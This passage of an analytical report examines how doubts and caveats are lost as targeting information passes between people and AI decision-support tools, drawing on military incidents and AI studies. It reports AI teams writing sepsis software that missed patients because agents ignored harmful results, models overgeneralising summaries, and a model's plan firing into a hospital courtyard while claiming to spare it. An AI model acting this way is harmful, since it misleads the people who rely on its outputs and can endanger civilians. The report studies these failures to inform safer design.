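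The special operations headquarters in Kandahar also kept a log. At 05:36, two minutes after the screeners reported a "possible weapon", the headquarters recorded a positive identification of 43 to 55 people carrying weapons. The entry may have drawn on other sightings from that night. It was written as a SALT report, which has fields for size, activity, location and time, but no field for how certain the observers were.

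Not all of this was an accident of transmission. In an analysis published by Article 36 (2022), a British group that works on the control of weapons, Alexander Holder argues that the people involved had already decided the strike was desirable, and used categories such as "military-aged male" to make it justifiable under the rules. The crew's eagerness to attack, plain in the transcript, supports his argument. McHale's finding that the crew "ignored or downplayed" signs of anything but an attacking force fits either explanation. But the crew's attitude mattered so much because every message from the screeners had to pass through the crew. If the chat had also gone directly to the ground team, the pilot could have added his opinion but could not have replaced the screeners'.

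A doubt can also be preserved word for word and still have no effect. In September 2016, coalition aircraft bombed Syrian government troops whom analysts had mistaken for Islamic State fighters. According to Air and Space Forces Magazine's *Mistaken Targeting, Communication Delays Caused Strike on Syrian Forces*, one analyst wrote in a chatroom that the camp could not belong to Islamic State because it had a tank, but the objection did not change the decision. The analysis had no "red team" to look for targeting mistakes, so nobody was specifically responsible for answering the analyst.

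### Different doubts, same output

A language model can replace several of these human relays at once. It might read a folder of reports, as some of Maven's tools do, and return a paragraph or fill in a field such as "site type". Suppose all ten reports in one folder identify a building as a command post. In a second folder, four reports identify the building as a command post, three identify it as a clinic and three don't specify its use. The model may enter "command post" for both folders.

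*Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem mathematically. Let π be the probabilities a model assigns to its possible outputs, and let Φ be an interface that passes on only the chosen output, y* = Φ(π). Many different values of π give the same y*. In the paper's example, an AI agent (a model that acts by using tools) has to choose one of three search queries.

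| State of the model | Query 1 | Query 2 | Query 3 | Entropy | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly sure | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.33 bits | Query 1 |
| Nearly tied | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 1.58 bits | Query 1 |

Entropy, H(π) = −Σ π(y) log₂ π(y), measures how widely the probability is spread. It is 0 when one choice is certain and 1.585 bits when three choices are equally likely. A later program that receives only "Query 1" can estimate how risky that query looks, but its estimate must be the same in both rows. To tell the rows apart, it needs either more information from the first model or access to the evidence.

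On this account, confidence laundering happens in three steps. First, the model has to choose one option, because a search tool accepts one query and a database field usually holds one value. It then passes the result to a component that uses it as a premise for its own work. That component relies too heavily on the result, because a correctly filled field looks like one that has been checked.

The first two steps follow from how such interfaces work, but the third is a claim about behaviour and needs evidence. Shi and colleagues report that every model they compared was less overconfident about an upstream output when it came with an uncertainty signal. In a more detailed but narrower experiment, they measured how much of the first model's uncertainty the next component could recover.

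The experimenters gave Qwen-1.5B, a very small language model, 600 questions from HotpotQA, a test whose questions require combining several facts. The model answered each question 20 times, each time writing a web search query and reading the results first. The experimenters grouped the answers by meaning and labelled a question "high uncertainty" if its answers were widely scattered. They then used a second program to predict this label from what the model passed on.

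| What the second program received | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The answer only | 0.618 | 0.703 |
| The answer and an uncertainty score | 0.667 | 0.767 |
| The answer and a written description of the uncertainty | 0.785 | 0.792 |
| The answer and data from the model's internal state | 0.874 | 0.893 |

AUROC is the chance that the program ranks a randomly chosen uncertain case above a randomly chosen certain one, so guessing gives 0.5. The accuracy figures are less impressive than they look. About 79 percent of the 600 questions counted as high uncertainty under the researchers' strict definition. If the test cases had the same mix, a program that always answered "uncertain" would have scored about 0.79, higher than the first two rows and roughly equal to the third.

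The proposed remedy, in the last row, is what Shi and colleagues call latent uncertainty. While computing an answer, a model produces large arrays of numbers that contain traces of alternatives to that answer. Engineers could condense these traces into a score, attach them to the next model's input as a few extra vectors, or pass part of the internal state across directly. The richer versions require compatible models and access to the internals of both. That would be awkward on a platform like Maven, which takes models from several companies and has already had to replace one supplier's.

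A staff officer can't read vectors, and the paper recommends pairing them with a readable summary when people have to inspect the result. The third row, the written description, is therefore the useful one for human readers. It achieved about two-thirds of the improvement in AUROC that the internal data did (0.167 of 0.256), and did much better than the bare score. This is some reason to have a model write a note such as "three reports call this a clinic" beside its answer, though the reader in this experiment was a program and people may respond differently.

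No version of the remedy can convey uncertainty that the model's internal state doesn't contain. The labels measure whether Qwen's repeated answers were consistent, not whether they were correct. A model given ten copies of one outdated record may produce the same answer 20 times. If a model had been given only the official entry for the school at Minab, its internal state might have contained hardly any uncertainty to pass on.

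### Do models drop qualifiers when they summarise?

A model can also drop a caveat that is stated plainly in its input. For *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025), Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee had ten models summarise scientific abstracts and articles, and checked 4,900 summaries for conclusions broader than those in the originals. One typical change is from past to present tense, so a treatment that "was effective" in a study becomes one that "is effective".

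Most of the models overgeneralised even when the researchers asked for accuracy. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B did so in 26 to 73 percent of cases. The odds of a broad generalisation were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in those written by human experts. If the experts overgeneralised in 10 percent of summaries, the models would do so in about 35 percent. Asking a model to avoid inaccuracies tended to make the problem worse.

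The same change would be harmful in an intelligence summary. "Drone crews saw armed men at the site on two of five days in early May" could become "Armed men use the site". The second sentence is hard to call false, but it omits the date, the number of sightings and the three days without one.

In Peters and Chin-Yee's tests, newer models tended to do worse than older ones, although Anthropic's Claude models did well throughout. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a larger study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, found some improvement on a broader measure. Journalists at 22 public broadcasters assessed about 3,000 answers to questions about the news. They found a significant problem in 45 percent of the answers, and 14 percent lacked necessary context. On the BBC's own set of questions, the share with a significant problem had fallen from 51 to 37 percent in about six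 months.

The two results are compatible, because a model can make fewer outright errors and still write too broadly. Both studies predate the models in use in late 2026, and neither used intelligence reports. Unlike scientific prose, those reports use fixed probability terms, so a model can be told to copy "unlikely" exactly, and a simple program can check that it did. A warning in ordinary language, such as the screeners' message about a child loading a car, is harder to protect this way.

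### Missing and contradictory reports: WARBENCH

A recommendation tool may have to work from whatever information is left after earlier relays. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how nine language models cope with this in 136 military scenarios, based on conflicts since 1945 with the names removed. Each model drafted a course of action for every scenario. A panel of three language models scored the plans from 0 to 10 for target selection, use of forces, timing and protection of friendly troops, and the researchers rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1.

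The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.84 with full information. Its score fell to 0.82 when the researchers deleted 20 percent of the sentences, 0.74 when they deleted 40 percent, and 0.52 when they deleted 60 percent. Contradictions did more harm than deletions: when the researchers replaced 40 percent of the data points with conflicting reports from apparently credible sources, it scored 0.48. Llama-3.2-3B, a small model that can run on a laptop, went from 0.17 to 0.06.

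The errors in the plans are more relevant to caveats than the scores are. When details of terrain and nearby civilians were missing but troop numbers remained, the models often just compared the numbers. When reports conflicted, the models tended to follow one and ignore the other. A commander who received such a plan would not learn that the reports had conflicted.

The drop in scores is less informative than it looks. Deleting most of a briefing removes facts that anyone would need to choose the right targets, and Li and colleagues give no scores for human officers with the same gaps. The marking scheme also has no points for asking for more information or advising delay, so a suitably cautious answer could score badly. The contradictory condition seems harder by design, since it replaces a true report with a false one. All three judges were also among the nine models tested, so they helped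 to mark their own answers.

The test is even weaker evidence about deployed systems. The researchers gave general-purpose models a written briefing and asked for a complete plan. An AI-DSS might have live databases, restrictions on its output and staff who notice gaps, any of which could improve the result. But it would also have bad handoffs upstream, which a tidy briefing leaves out. Newer models have also replaced several of those tested in early 2026. Still, the benchmark gives a buyer good reason to ask what a system does when two reports disagree, and to insist on seeing an example.

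### Responsibility in teams of agents

In Uruzgan, as in the Syrian case, nobody had a duty to answer the doubts that were raised. The officer on night duty at the Kandahar headquarters acknowledged each report with "Roger, copy" and woke none of the senior officers. He told McHale that he "just monitored and saw what happened". The ground commander was responsible for judging how the possible presence of children affected the rules for an attack. When the drone's pilot discussed the question, he said he was not too worried from the crew's standpoint.

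Teams of AI agents can divide responsibility in a similar way. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu et al., 2026) compared single agents with teams on 12 tasks and found that teams of well-behaved models could behave worse than one such model alone. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) then investigated why.

In the main task, agents wrote software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions told them to catch at least 95 percent of cases and spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average, but no solution could do both. In some runs one agent did all the work, and in others a manager agent split it among eight programmer agents. The experimenters ran each arrangement about 30 times on each of five Claude models.

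Teams usually wrote software that missed more sepsis patients than software written by single agents. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and no more than 5 for the two weaker models. But more capable models are not always worse in teams. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points.

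Agents in teams tended to stay within their own part of the job. They ran the complete program on real data less often, so they discovered fewer harmful results, and they were less likely to fix the ones they did discover. After the researchers adjusted for these three behaviours, the average advantage of a single agent on the sepsis task shrank from 24 points to 4. That supports diffusion of responsibility as the main cause. However, another model had judged the behaviours from the transcripts with each run's outcome available to it. It had to quote evidence for every judgment, but the outcome could still have influenced which evidence it picked out. On the news task, the same explanation held up consistently for only one of the five models.

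Several obvious remedies did not reliably close the gap on the sepsis task:

- having agents review each other's work, even with instructions to look for safety problems
- telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system
- requiring programmers to report any safety concern to the manager
- adding a group chat, which helped somewhat with the two most capable models

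The most reliable remedy was for the manager to write a document setting out what safety required of the whole system, and then make one agent the safety lead, with permission to change any part of the work. Appointing a lead without the document was next best but gave uneven results, and the document alone helped only modestly. Using both also worked best on the news task, though it left a gap of 8 points with Opus 4.6.

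The third remedy on the list, reporting a concern to somebody senior, failed. That is a warning for military staffs, because the doubting intelligence officer did roughly the same before the Belgrade bombing. The safety lead, by contrast, could fix the problem itself. A military equivalent might be a named officer who reads the original messages and can put a target on hold. The experiments support this only indirectly. Srinivasan and colleagues used only Claude models and no military tasks, and their agents were building software, whereas a targeting staff passes reports along under time pressure.

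### Can models find the caveats that staff miss?

The cases give little support to the idea that people are safer relays than models. The screeners at Uruzgan correctly identified children, but people lost the message afterwards. A model does not get tired or want to fire a missile, and it can read every line of a chat log.

A 2024 study in *Nature Medicine* by Dave Van Veen and colleagues found evidence that models can summarise as well as experts. Ten physicians compared summaries of medical records by medical experts with summaries by models adapted to the task. They rated the best model's summaries as equivalent in 45 percent of cases and better in 36 percent. The study used different models and tests from Peters and Chin-Yee's, so the results may not conflict. Van Veen's team adapted its models to each type of document and asked whether a summary was complete, correct and concise, while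 Peters and Chin-Yee tested general chatbots for one particular fault. A force that buys a general chatbot to summarise intelligence reports is closer to the situation Peters and Chin-Yee tested.

WARBENCH adds some support. Turning on step-by-step reasoning in five models raised the share of legally compliant decisions by an average of 3.8 percentage points. With reasoning on, the models were more likely to bring up legal limits, such as a target's protected status, before settling on a plan. Five models that judged plans for legal violations agreed with human experts 89 percent of the time when they used the experts' checklist, and 71 percent without it. The checklist also cut the share of lawful plans wrongly flagged as violations from 20 percent to about 6 percent. The sample was small, at 27 scenarios.

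A model may mention a caveat without acting on it. In a sample answer published by Li and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3.2 has to clear a road past a building that shares a courtyard with a maternity hospital. Its plan includes a long passage about sparing the hospital and forbids the tanks to fire at the building next door. But it also orders snipers to shoot the fuel cans on the enemy's trucks, which the researchers say are in the shared courtyard. A hurried reader could easily take the paragraph on humanitarian law as proof that the plan protects the hospital.

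These abilities are probably best used to point out differences between the original messages, with staff still reading those messages themselves and the model kept out of the relay. A caveat the model missed would then be no more likely to be lost than before. If the next person read only the model's summary, any caveat it dropped would be lost to everyone downstream. At Uruzgan, a program that compared messages could have shown the ground team that the screeners had written "two children" in the chat where the pilot said "two possible children" over the radio. It would have needed a link to the ground team that did not run through the pilot.

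## From recommendation to commander: what people accept and what they check

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, wrote in March 2026 that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a CSET report on AI in military decisions, opens with his statement. How much protection a human decision offers depends on the information the person sees. Earlier handoffs may already have removed the date, the runner-up label and the doubts. At the last handoff, people can also trust a faulty tool too much or a good one too little.

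### What the screen shows and leaves out

When people carried out each step of targeting separately, one officer could agree that an object was a truck and another could still refuse to call it hostile. In *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a report for the International Committee of the Red Cross, Arthur Holland Michel warns that software can merge such steps into a single output, so that the user only approves or rejects a finished plan. An officer who doubts the identification but agrees with the choice of weapon must then accept or reject both together.

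Decision-support software can remove options before a commander sees them. War on the Rocks (2026) contrasts this with ordinary automation bias, in which a commander sees several plausible targets and gives the recommended one too much weight. More scepticism would help with automation bias, but it can't restore targets that the software filtered out an hour earlier. Reports can also leave out where a claim came from. The NZ Herald reported that intelligence reports to senior Israeli leaders did not indicate how the intelligence was derived, so a reader could not tell whether it came from human analysts.

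People tend to favour the top of a list. In a 2007 experiment by Bing Pan and colleagues, students still favoured the first links on a page of Google results after the researchers had secretly reversed the order. The order may depend on a setting that the user never sees. Suppose a tool scores aircraft from 0 to 1 on speed and on low risk to civilians. Aircraft A gets 0.9 for speed and 0.3 for low risk, while B gets 0.4 and 0.9. If speed counts for 60 percent of the total, A ranks first with 0.66 to B's 0.60. If the two count equally, B ranks first with 0.65 to A's 0.60.

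Colours and defaults can have the same effect. If a map draws every unidentified vehicle in the colour for enemy forces, users start by assuming those vehicles are hostile, though nobody has judged them to be. If approving a target takes one click but rejecting it requires a written reason, a tired officer has a small incentive to approve.

These designs are invented, but real ones have caused trouble. In 2018, Hawaii's emergency agency sent the public a false warning of a missile attack. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a set of CSET case studies, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) blame a badly designed drop-down menu. The employee who sent the warning later said he had mistaken a drill for a real attack. If so, a clearer menu would not have stopped him, and the failure began in the voice message announcing the drill.

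Designers also have to decide whether software may overrule a person. Airbus flight controls set hard limits that pilots cannot exceed, while Boeing's warn pilots but let them exceed the limits. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita note that both companies' aircraft have good safety records. A strike tool could refuse to send an order against a building on the no-strike list, or it could show a warning that the commander can dismiss. Refusal protects better against haste, since commanders reportedly bypassed warnings before the Minab strike. But if the list is outdated, refusal could block a lawful attack on a former clinic from which troops are firing.

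### Wrong advice, right advice and overreading

Automation bias leads people to accept wrong advice from software. The opposite tendency, to reject software's advice even when it is right, is called algorithm aversion. In both cases the person has understood the advice, but people can also misunderstand a correct output by taking it to mean more than it does.

The ICRC report uses two examples to show how much outputs about the same object can differ. The first output classifies a vehicle as an armoured fighting vehicle. The second predicts with 85 percent confidence that it is an enemy tank and a threat, and recommends long-range artillery. A user who receives the first output but acts as if it were the second has assumed without evidence that the vehicle is an enemy and a threat.

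People more easily read too much into advice when it is given in words. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI model advised people whether someone was more likely over or under 21. "More likely" could mean 51 percent or 95 percent, depending on a threshold the participants didn't know. The paper concludes that people may not treat such advice as evidence of a known strength.

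The attack on Barakat and two other men near the Syrian village of Barisha, during the 2019 raid on al-Baghdadi, may be a case of overreading. Most US surveillance was pointed at al-Baghdadi's compound when Maven picked out the men's vehicle about 300 metres away. Shabibi (2026) writes in *Maven's dawn*, the Airwars version of the investigation, that Maven's role became public only that year, in Manson's book. The public account of that role therefore rests on Manson's reporting alone. The US military rejected Barakat's claim of harm. Shabibi writes in The Intercept that the military's second review, which is unpublished, followed an investigation by the broadcaster NPR.

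On this account, Maven correctly detected the vehicle, but the decision to attack also required someone to judge, for example, whether the people inside were fighters or whether the vehicle threatened the raiding force. A commander might have based these judgments on the vehicle's direction or on a failure to stop, but neither would have been part of the detection.

Nothing published shows that the commander confused the two. Maven still mattered, because a vehicle that nobody had noticed would not have been attacked. Barisha would count as a success in a test that checked only whether the detection was correct and whether the commander acted on it.

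### How often people follow wrong advice

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment, which tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from an aircraft's shape whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The experimenters described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and made the advice right or wrong at random.

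People changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated rate was 20 percent among people with the least background in AI, rose to a peak of 25 percent among those with more, and fell to 16 percent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a "beginner's bubble", in which people who know a little about AI trust it most. The differences are modest, and the figure for experts is based on few people, since three-quarters of the sample scored below about 0.31 for AI background and the highest score was close to 0.9. Describing the AI as extensively tested raised the rate of changed answers by less than 2 percentage points.

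The switching rate counts people who abandon a right answer together with people who correct a wrong one. Someone who misidentifies an aircraft and then follows correct advice has used the tool well, yet still adds to the rate.

Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) separated the two in *What is Human in Judgment?* by giving the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and comparing them with 702 people of similar age from the earlier survey who had also attended university. The table covers the rounds with AI advice in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the answer.

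| Outcome | Public (1,592 rounds) | Cadets (516 rounds) |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to wrong advice | 143 (9.0%) | 20 (3.9%) |
| Did not switch to right advice | 718 (45.1%) | 229 (44.4%) |

The percentages in the first row are shares of all rounds, but the advice was wrong in only about half of them. In those rounds, the public followed the advice about 18 percent of the time and the cadets about 8 percent. The cadets were also better at the task. They identified 77 percent of aircraft correctly during practice, while the public identified 52 percent, hardly better than guessing. People who are guessing have less reason to stick to an answer, but the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, age, sex and background in AI.

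Kahn and colleagues call the second row algorithm aversion and conclude that both groups were more prone to it than to automation bias. The numbers don't support this well. If 236 cadets each played five easier rounds and got AI advice in four-ninths of them, there should be about 524 rounds with advice, close to the 516 in the table. The table therefore seems to include rounds in which the advice agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet who was already right had no reason to switch, and this probably accounts for most of the 229 "rejections".

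*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance on AI, describes two better measures, which count only cases where the person and the AI initially disagreed. Relative AI reliance is how often people switched to the AI's answer when they were wrong and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is how often people kept their own answer when they were right and the AI was wrong. If the West Point results were published in this form, they would show whether cadets reject good advice as often as civilians do.

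More of the cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than people, while the public clearly leaned towards agreeing. The cadets gave more weight to how well tested an adviser was than to whether it was human. Neither factor made a significant difference among the comparable civilians.

In an Australian experiment, AI advice had no detectable effect, good or bad, on decisions to shoot. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, had 81 officer cadets each watch 12 short videos as the gunner of a remote weapon. A stranger approached friendly troops with a rifle, a camera or a phone, and the cadets decided whether to shoot. Some videos had correct AI labels on the objects, some had incorrect ones and some had none. The official report on the experiment, *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical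 Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, 2026), limits this finding to fairly simple situations in which people trust their own eyes. With 81 participants, the experiment could also have missed a small effect.

An Israeli study is closer to the position of commanders, who usually can't see the target. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of a real targeting system. They ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract in Schneier (2026), *AI for Military Support*. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from an AI-DSS, especially if the expected harm to civilians was high. More detailed information removed the gap. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary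 Battlefields*, adds that the team found no automation bias, and cautions that this is a single study. Neither summary gives effect sizes.

This is good evidence against the assumption that soldiers defer to software simply because it is software. It is weaker evidence that they check enough, because they might trust both software and human officers too much, but trust the officers more. The gap may have closed because more detail helped participants judge the evidence, or just because it made the software more persuasive.

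All these results may understate automation bias in daily use. In the aircraft experiments, the advice was right only half the time, which is no better than chance when there are two possible answers. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate tools than with tools whose accuracy varied. An officer whose tool has been right for three weeks has more reason to stop checking it than a cadet who first used it ten minutes ago. The experiments also had no long queue of targets like the one behind the disputed reports that reviews in Gaza lasted seconds.

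### What confidence figures, explanations and delays do

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) sorts attempts to improve people's reliance on AI into three kinds: giving them more information, making them think before they accept advice, and training them. It warns that these attempts may not work.

Showing people the model's confidence has had mixed results. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) reviews a 2020 experiment by Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy in which confidence scores brought people's trust closer to the model's actual performance but did not by themselves improve the decisions that people and the model made together. This can happen if both tend to make mistakes on the same cases. A person who sees a score of 0.55 then has good reason to doubt the model's answer but does not have a better one.

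In 2022, Kailas Vodrahalli, Tobias Gerstenberg and James Zou found that people made more accurate decisions when the display exaggerated the model's confidence, probably because they had been giving good advice too little weight. A targeting staff should not copy this, because the inflated figure would also reach lawyers, later programs and the official record, and those uses require an accurate figure.

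In a 2021 study by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was right. *From Text to Trust* (2025) tested analyses written by a language model and found no significant change in accuracy, overreliance or underreliance. Participants predicted people's incomes and whether offenders would reoffend, and the results were no different when they saw the analyses all at once or one after another.

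What an explanation says seems to matter more than whether one is given. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering quiz questions with AI, explanations that cited specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching by 12 percent. In targeting, the equivalent would be "long tubes visible on the truck bed", which an analyst can check in the image, unlike "matches known launcher patterns".

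Asking people to decide before they see the advice makes them more independent, which is a disadvantage when the advice is good. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) analysed 206 cases, from 27 people solving visual puzzles, in which the person's first answer differed from the AI's. Each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale multiplied the odds of adopting the AI's answer by 0.58. If half of the people at one level adopted it, about 37 percent would at the next level up. This helps confident people when their first answer is right but harms them when it is wrong.

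In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues found that asking people for a judgment before showing them the AI's can do harm. In their experiment with 19 veterinary radiologists, those who recorded a provisional diagnosis first were less likely to agree with the AI's, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion. A military version of this procedure could automatically send every disagreement to another analyst.

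Some evidence supports making people wait before they see a recommendation. In *To Trust or to Think*, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos (2021) had 199 people choose ingredients for healthier meals. Some had to answer before seeing the advice, some had to wait for it and some had to ask for it. Taken together, these designs reduced acceptance of wrong advice compared with ordinary explanations, but participants disliked the designs that worked best. A 30-second wait on each of 1,000 targets would take just over eight hours of staff time, which a large headquarters can spare. It is harder to maintain a rule that users dislike if a commander wants targets quickly.

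### How far training helps

CSET recommends that people pass an examination before they operate an AI-DSS in lethal operations. The West Point results support this idea somewhat, since cadets learn about AI and made fewer errors. But the Army also selects its cadets, and the two surveys were three years apart. To isolate the effect of training, researchers would have to train a randomly chosen group of cadets and compare them with the rest.

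The case studies by Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita show that training cannot prevent all misuse of automated systems. Tesla sold a driver-assistance system without requiring training, and US regulators found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse apparently played a part. Training would probably have prevented some of them. But Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, surely knew more about the system than most customers, and he wrote that he had missed motorway exits while using it because he was absorbed in emails and calls.

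Airline pilots get far more training than drivers, but it covers only what their instructors know about the aircraft. Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down, to the 737 Max and did not explain it well to pilots. Two crashes followed, killing 346 people. Replacing a model behind Maven's screens carries a similar risk, because users' training may not cover how the new model behaves.

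Training can also teach the wrong habit. Rote drills contributed to Patriot missile crews' excessive trust in their system in 2003. The Navy taught Aegis crews to rely on their own judgment, and Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita present the Vincennes shootdown as a case in which the crew disregarded correct output from the system. That is fair for the aircraft's altitude but less so for its identity, because the IFF console's listening window stayed in place instead of following the aircraft, which misled the operator. Better training might have helped the crew with the stress, but it would not have changed how the window worked.

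### When people stop heeding warnings

If too many alerts are false, people may start to ignore the true ones, which is known as alarm fatigue. In a 1995 experiment by James Bliss, Richard Gilson and John Deaton, most participants responded to about the same share of alarms as were true. Suppose staff did the same with the launcher detector described earlier, for which 90 of 585 alerts are true. If they couldn't tell true alerts from false ones, they would follow up about 15 percent of all alerts and find about 14 of the 90 launchers.

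Ignoring alerts can be a reasonable response to the workload, and telling staff to be more vigilant doesn't give them more time. At ten minutes per check, going through all 585 alerts would take 97.5 hours, or more than an hour for each launcher found.

Frequent false alerts don't always lead people to ignore true ones, though. Christopher Wickens and colleagues studied US air traffic control in 2009 and found that about 45 percent of collision alerts were false, but they found no sign that controllers at centres with more false alerts neglected true ones. Controllers have their own radar picture and often act before the alert sounds. A commander who depends on the software for both the picture and the warning has less information with which to judge the warning.

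Warnings can also overwhelm people within minutes. In 2009 ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot switched off. The crew then put the aircraft into a stall, and all 228 people on board died. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita cite the flurry of alerts as one reason the pilots failed to recognise the stall. The stall warning was also misleading, because it stopped when the measured speed fell so low that the software treated the reading as invalid, and it returned when a pilot correctly lowered the nose.

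A targeting tool could mislead its users in the same way if it checked for civilians only while the video was good enough to analyse. If smoke covered the street, the civilian warning would disappear, and staff could conclude that no civilians were there. The display would need a separate "unable to check" message.

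## How decision authority moves without anyone ordering it

A commander can heed every warning on the screen and still have little left to decide. When an engineer chooses a setting or a headquarters sets a daily number of targets, they can make a decision that used to be the commander's before the briefing even starts. This authority shift leaves formal responsibility where it was, so no order records it and often nobody notices. It can happen in at least four ways, and several of them can affect the same target.

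### Defaults, thresholds, shortlists and pace

When a system acts by default unless somebody stops it, silence counts as approval. Suppose a defensive system fires after 60 seconds at anything it classes as hostile, and the crew can properly examine only six of ten objects in that time. Whoever set the default, perhaps years earlier, decided the other four cases. Databases also have defaults, but these take effect more slowly. An entry keeps its code until someone changes it, which is why the school at Minab remained listed as a naval base in the official record.

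When software uses a score threshold to select possible targets for review, a person still approves each one, but the engineer who set the threshold has already decided which ones that person sees. Suppose the software scores 10,000 vehicles, with 300 above 0.90 and 1,200 above 0.80. Lowering the threshold from 0.90 to 0.80 quadruples the list. An order to attack four times as many vehicles would normally need a senior officer's approval. A software team may make a configuration change that could have the same effect without asking anyone else, because its members think of it as tuning.

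A shortlist excludes options before the commander sees them. A tool that lists only aircraft able to strike within ten minutes leaves out the one that would arrive after fourteen with a smaller bomb. Maven compares aircraft by time to strike, distance and fuel, which is a sensible way to choose an aircraft but doesn't help the commander decide whether to strike at all. Because the comparison covers only aircraft, it doesn't include the option to keep watching. The commander can still say no, but has to think of the alternative without the tool's help.

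When the pace is high, people formally keep the power to reject a target but have only enough time to accept it, because agreeing is quicker than checking. Faster software can cause this even if nobody changes the checks. If preparing a target takes 50 minutes and checking it takes ten, checking is a sixth of the total time. If preparation drops to five minutes, checking becomes two-thirds of the total, which makes it the obvious next place to save time.

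### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft and killed three airmen. The software had classed the friendly aircraft as missiles, whereas at Dhahran in 1991 a Patriot had lost track of a real missile. Most public information about the shootdowns comes from two official summaries. One is from the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon, whose full report remains classified. The other, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), covers the RAF inquiry into the first shootdown.

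The Patriots' job in that war was to stop ballistic missiles. They had no general air-defence role, but they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. They targeted a British jet under this self-defence exception.

Late on 22 March, as an RAF Tornado began its descent to its base in Kuwait, its flight profile matched the Patriot software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. The criteria were very broad because programmers had based them on the many such missiles available worldwide. The British board thought they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

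The battery queried the aircraft's IFF and got no reply. The IFF had most likely lost power without triggering a cockpit warning. Ground crew had checked it before the engines started, but the board found no firm evidence that it responded to any query during the mission. The battery could send the encrypted query, Mode 4, but nobody had loaded its codes for Mode 1, the unencrypted form that all coalition aircraft used. The board counted the missing codes as a contributory factor, though loading them would have made no difference if the power failure had disabled the whole IFF set.

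The missing IFF reply may also have counted twice. The software treats the lack of a reply as one reason to class a track as hostile. The crew therefore saw a hostile symbol and an unanswered query, which looked like separate pieces of evidence but were partly based on the same missing reply.

The crew could not easily reach anyone who could have corrected their air picture. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they talked to battalion headquarters through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery and had no wider view of the airspace. FlightGlobal (2004) describes the battery as operating "in autonomous mode", and the board uses similar language. In the board's account, this means that the battery was working separately from other units, and the missile was still launched by the crew rather than automatically.

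The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and this crew's training had focused more on generic threats than on false alarms. Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, because the software would have reclassified it as its path changed. The board found that the crew were fully trained and had complied with their rules, although The Register (2004) repeats a description of "inexperienced US troops". The defence minister, Caplin (2004), told Parliament that the battery had misidentified the jet "in following its self-defence rules of engagement".

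The crew formally made the decision to fire. But much of it was settled beforehand by the people who wrote the classification criteria and those who wrote rules under which a match was enough to shoot, though none of them had chosen to attack a Tornado.

On 2 April Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18C returning to the carrier Kitty Hawk and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The software had classed this aircraft as a ballistic missile. The Defense Science Board's public summary gives no sequence of events, but Paul Scharre, who led the drafting of the Pentagon's first directive on autonomous weapons, does in *Army of None* (2018). By his account, a false missile track appeared and an officer told the battery to bring its launchers to "ready". The officer meant this as preparation, but the system was set to fire automatically, and making the launchers ready removed the last barrier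 to firing. If that is right, a default setting explains the second shootdown much more fully than it explains the first.

In a third incident, a US fighter fired on a Patriot battery, taking it for an enemy missile site. Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* reports that the Patriot had mistakenly tracked the fighter first.

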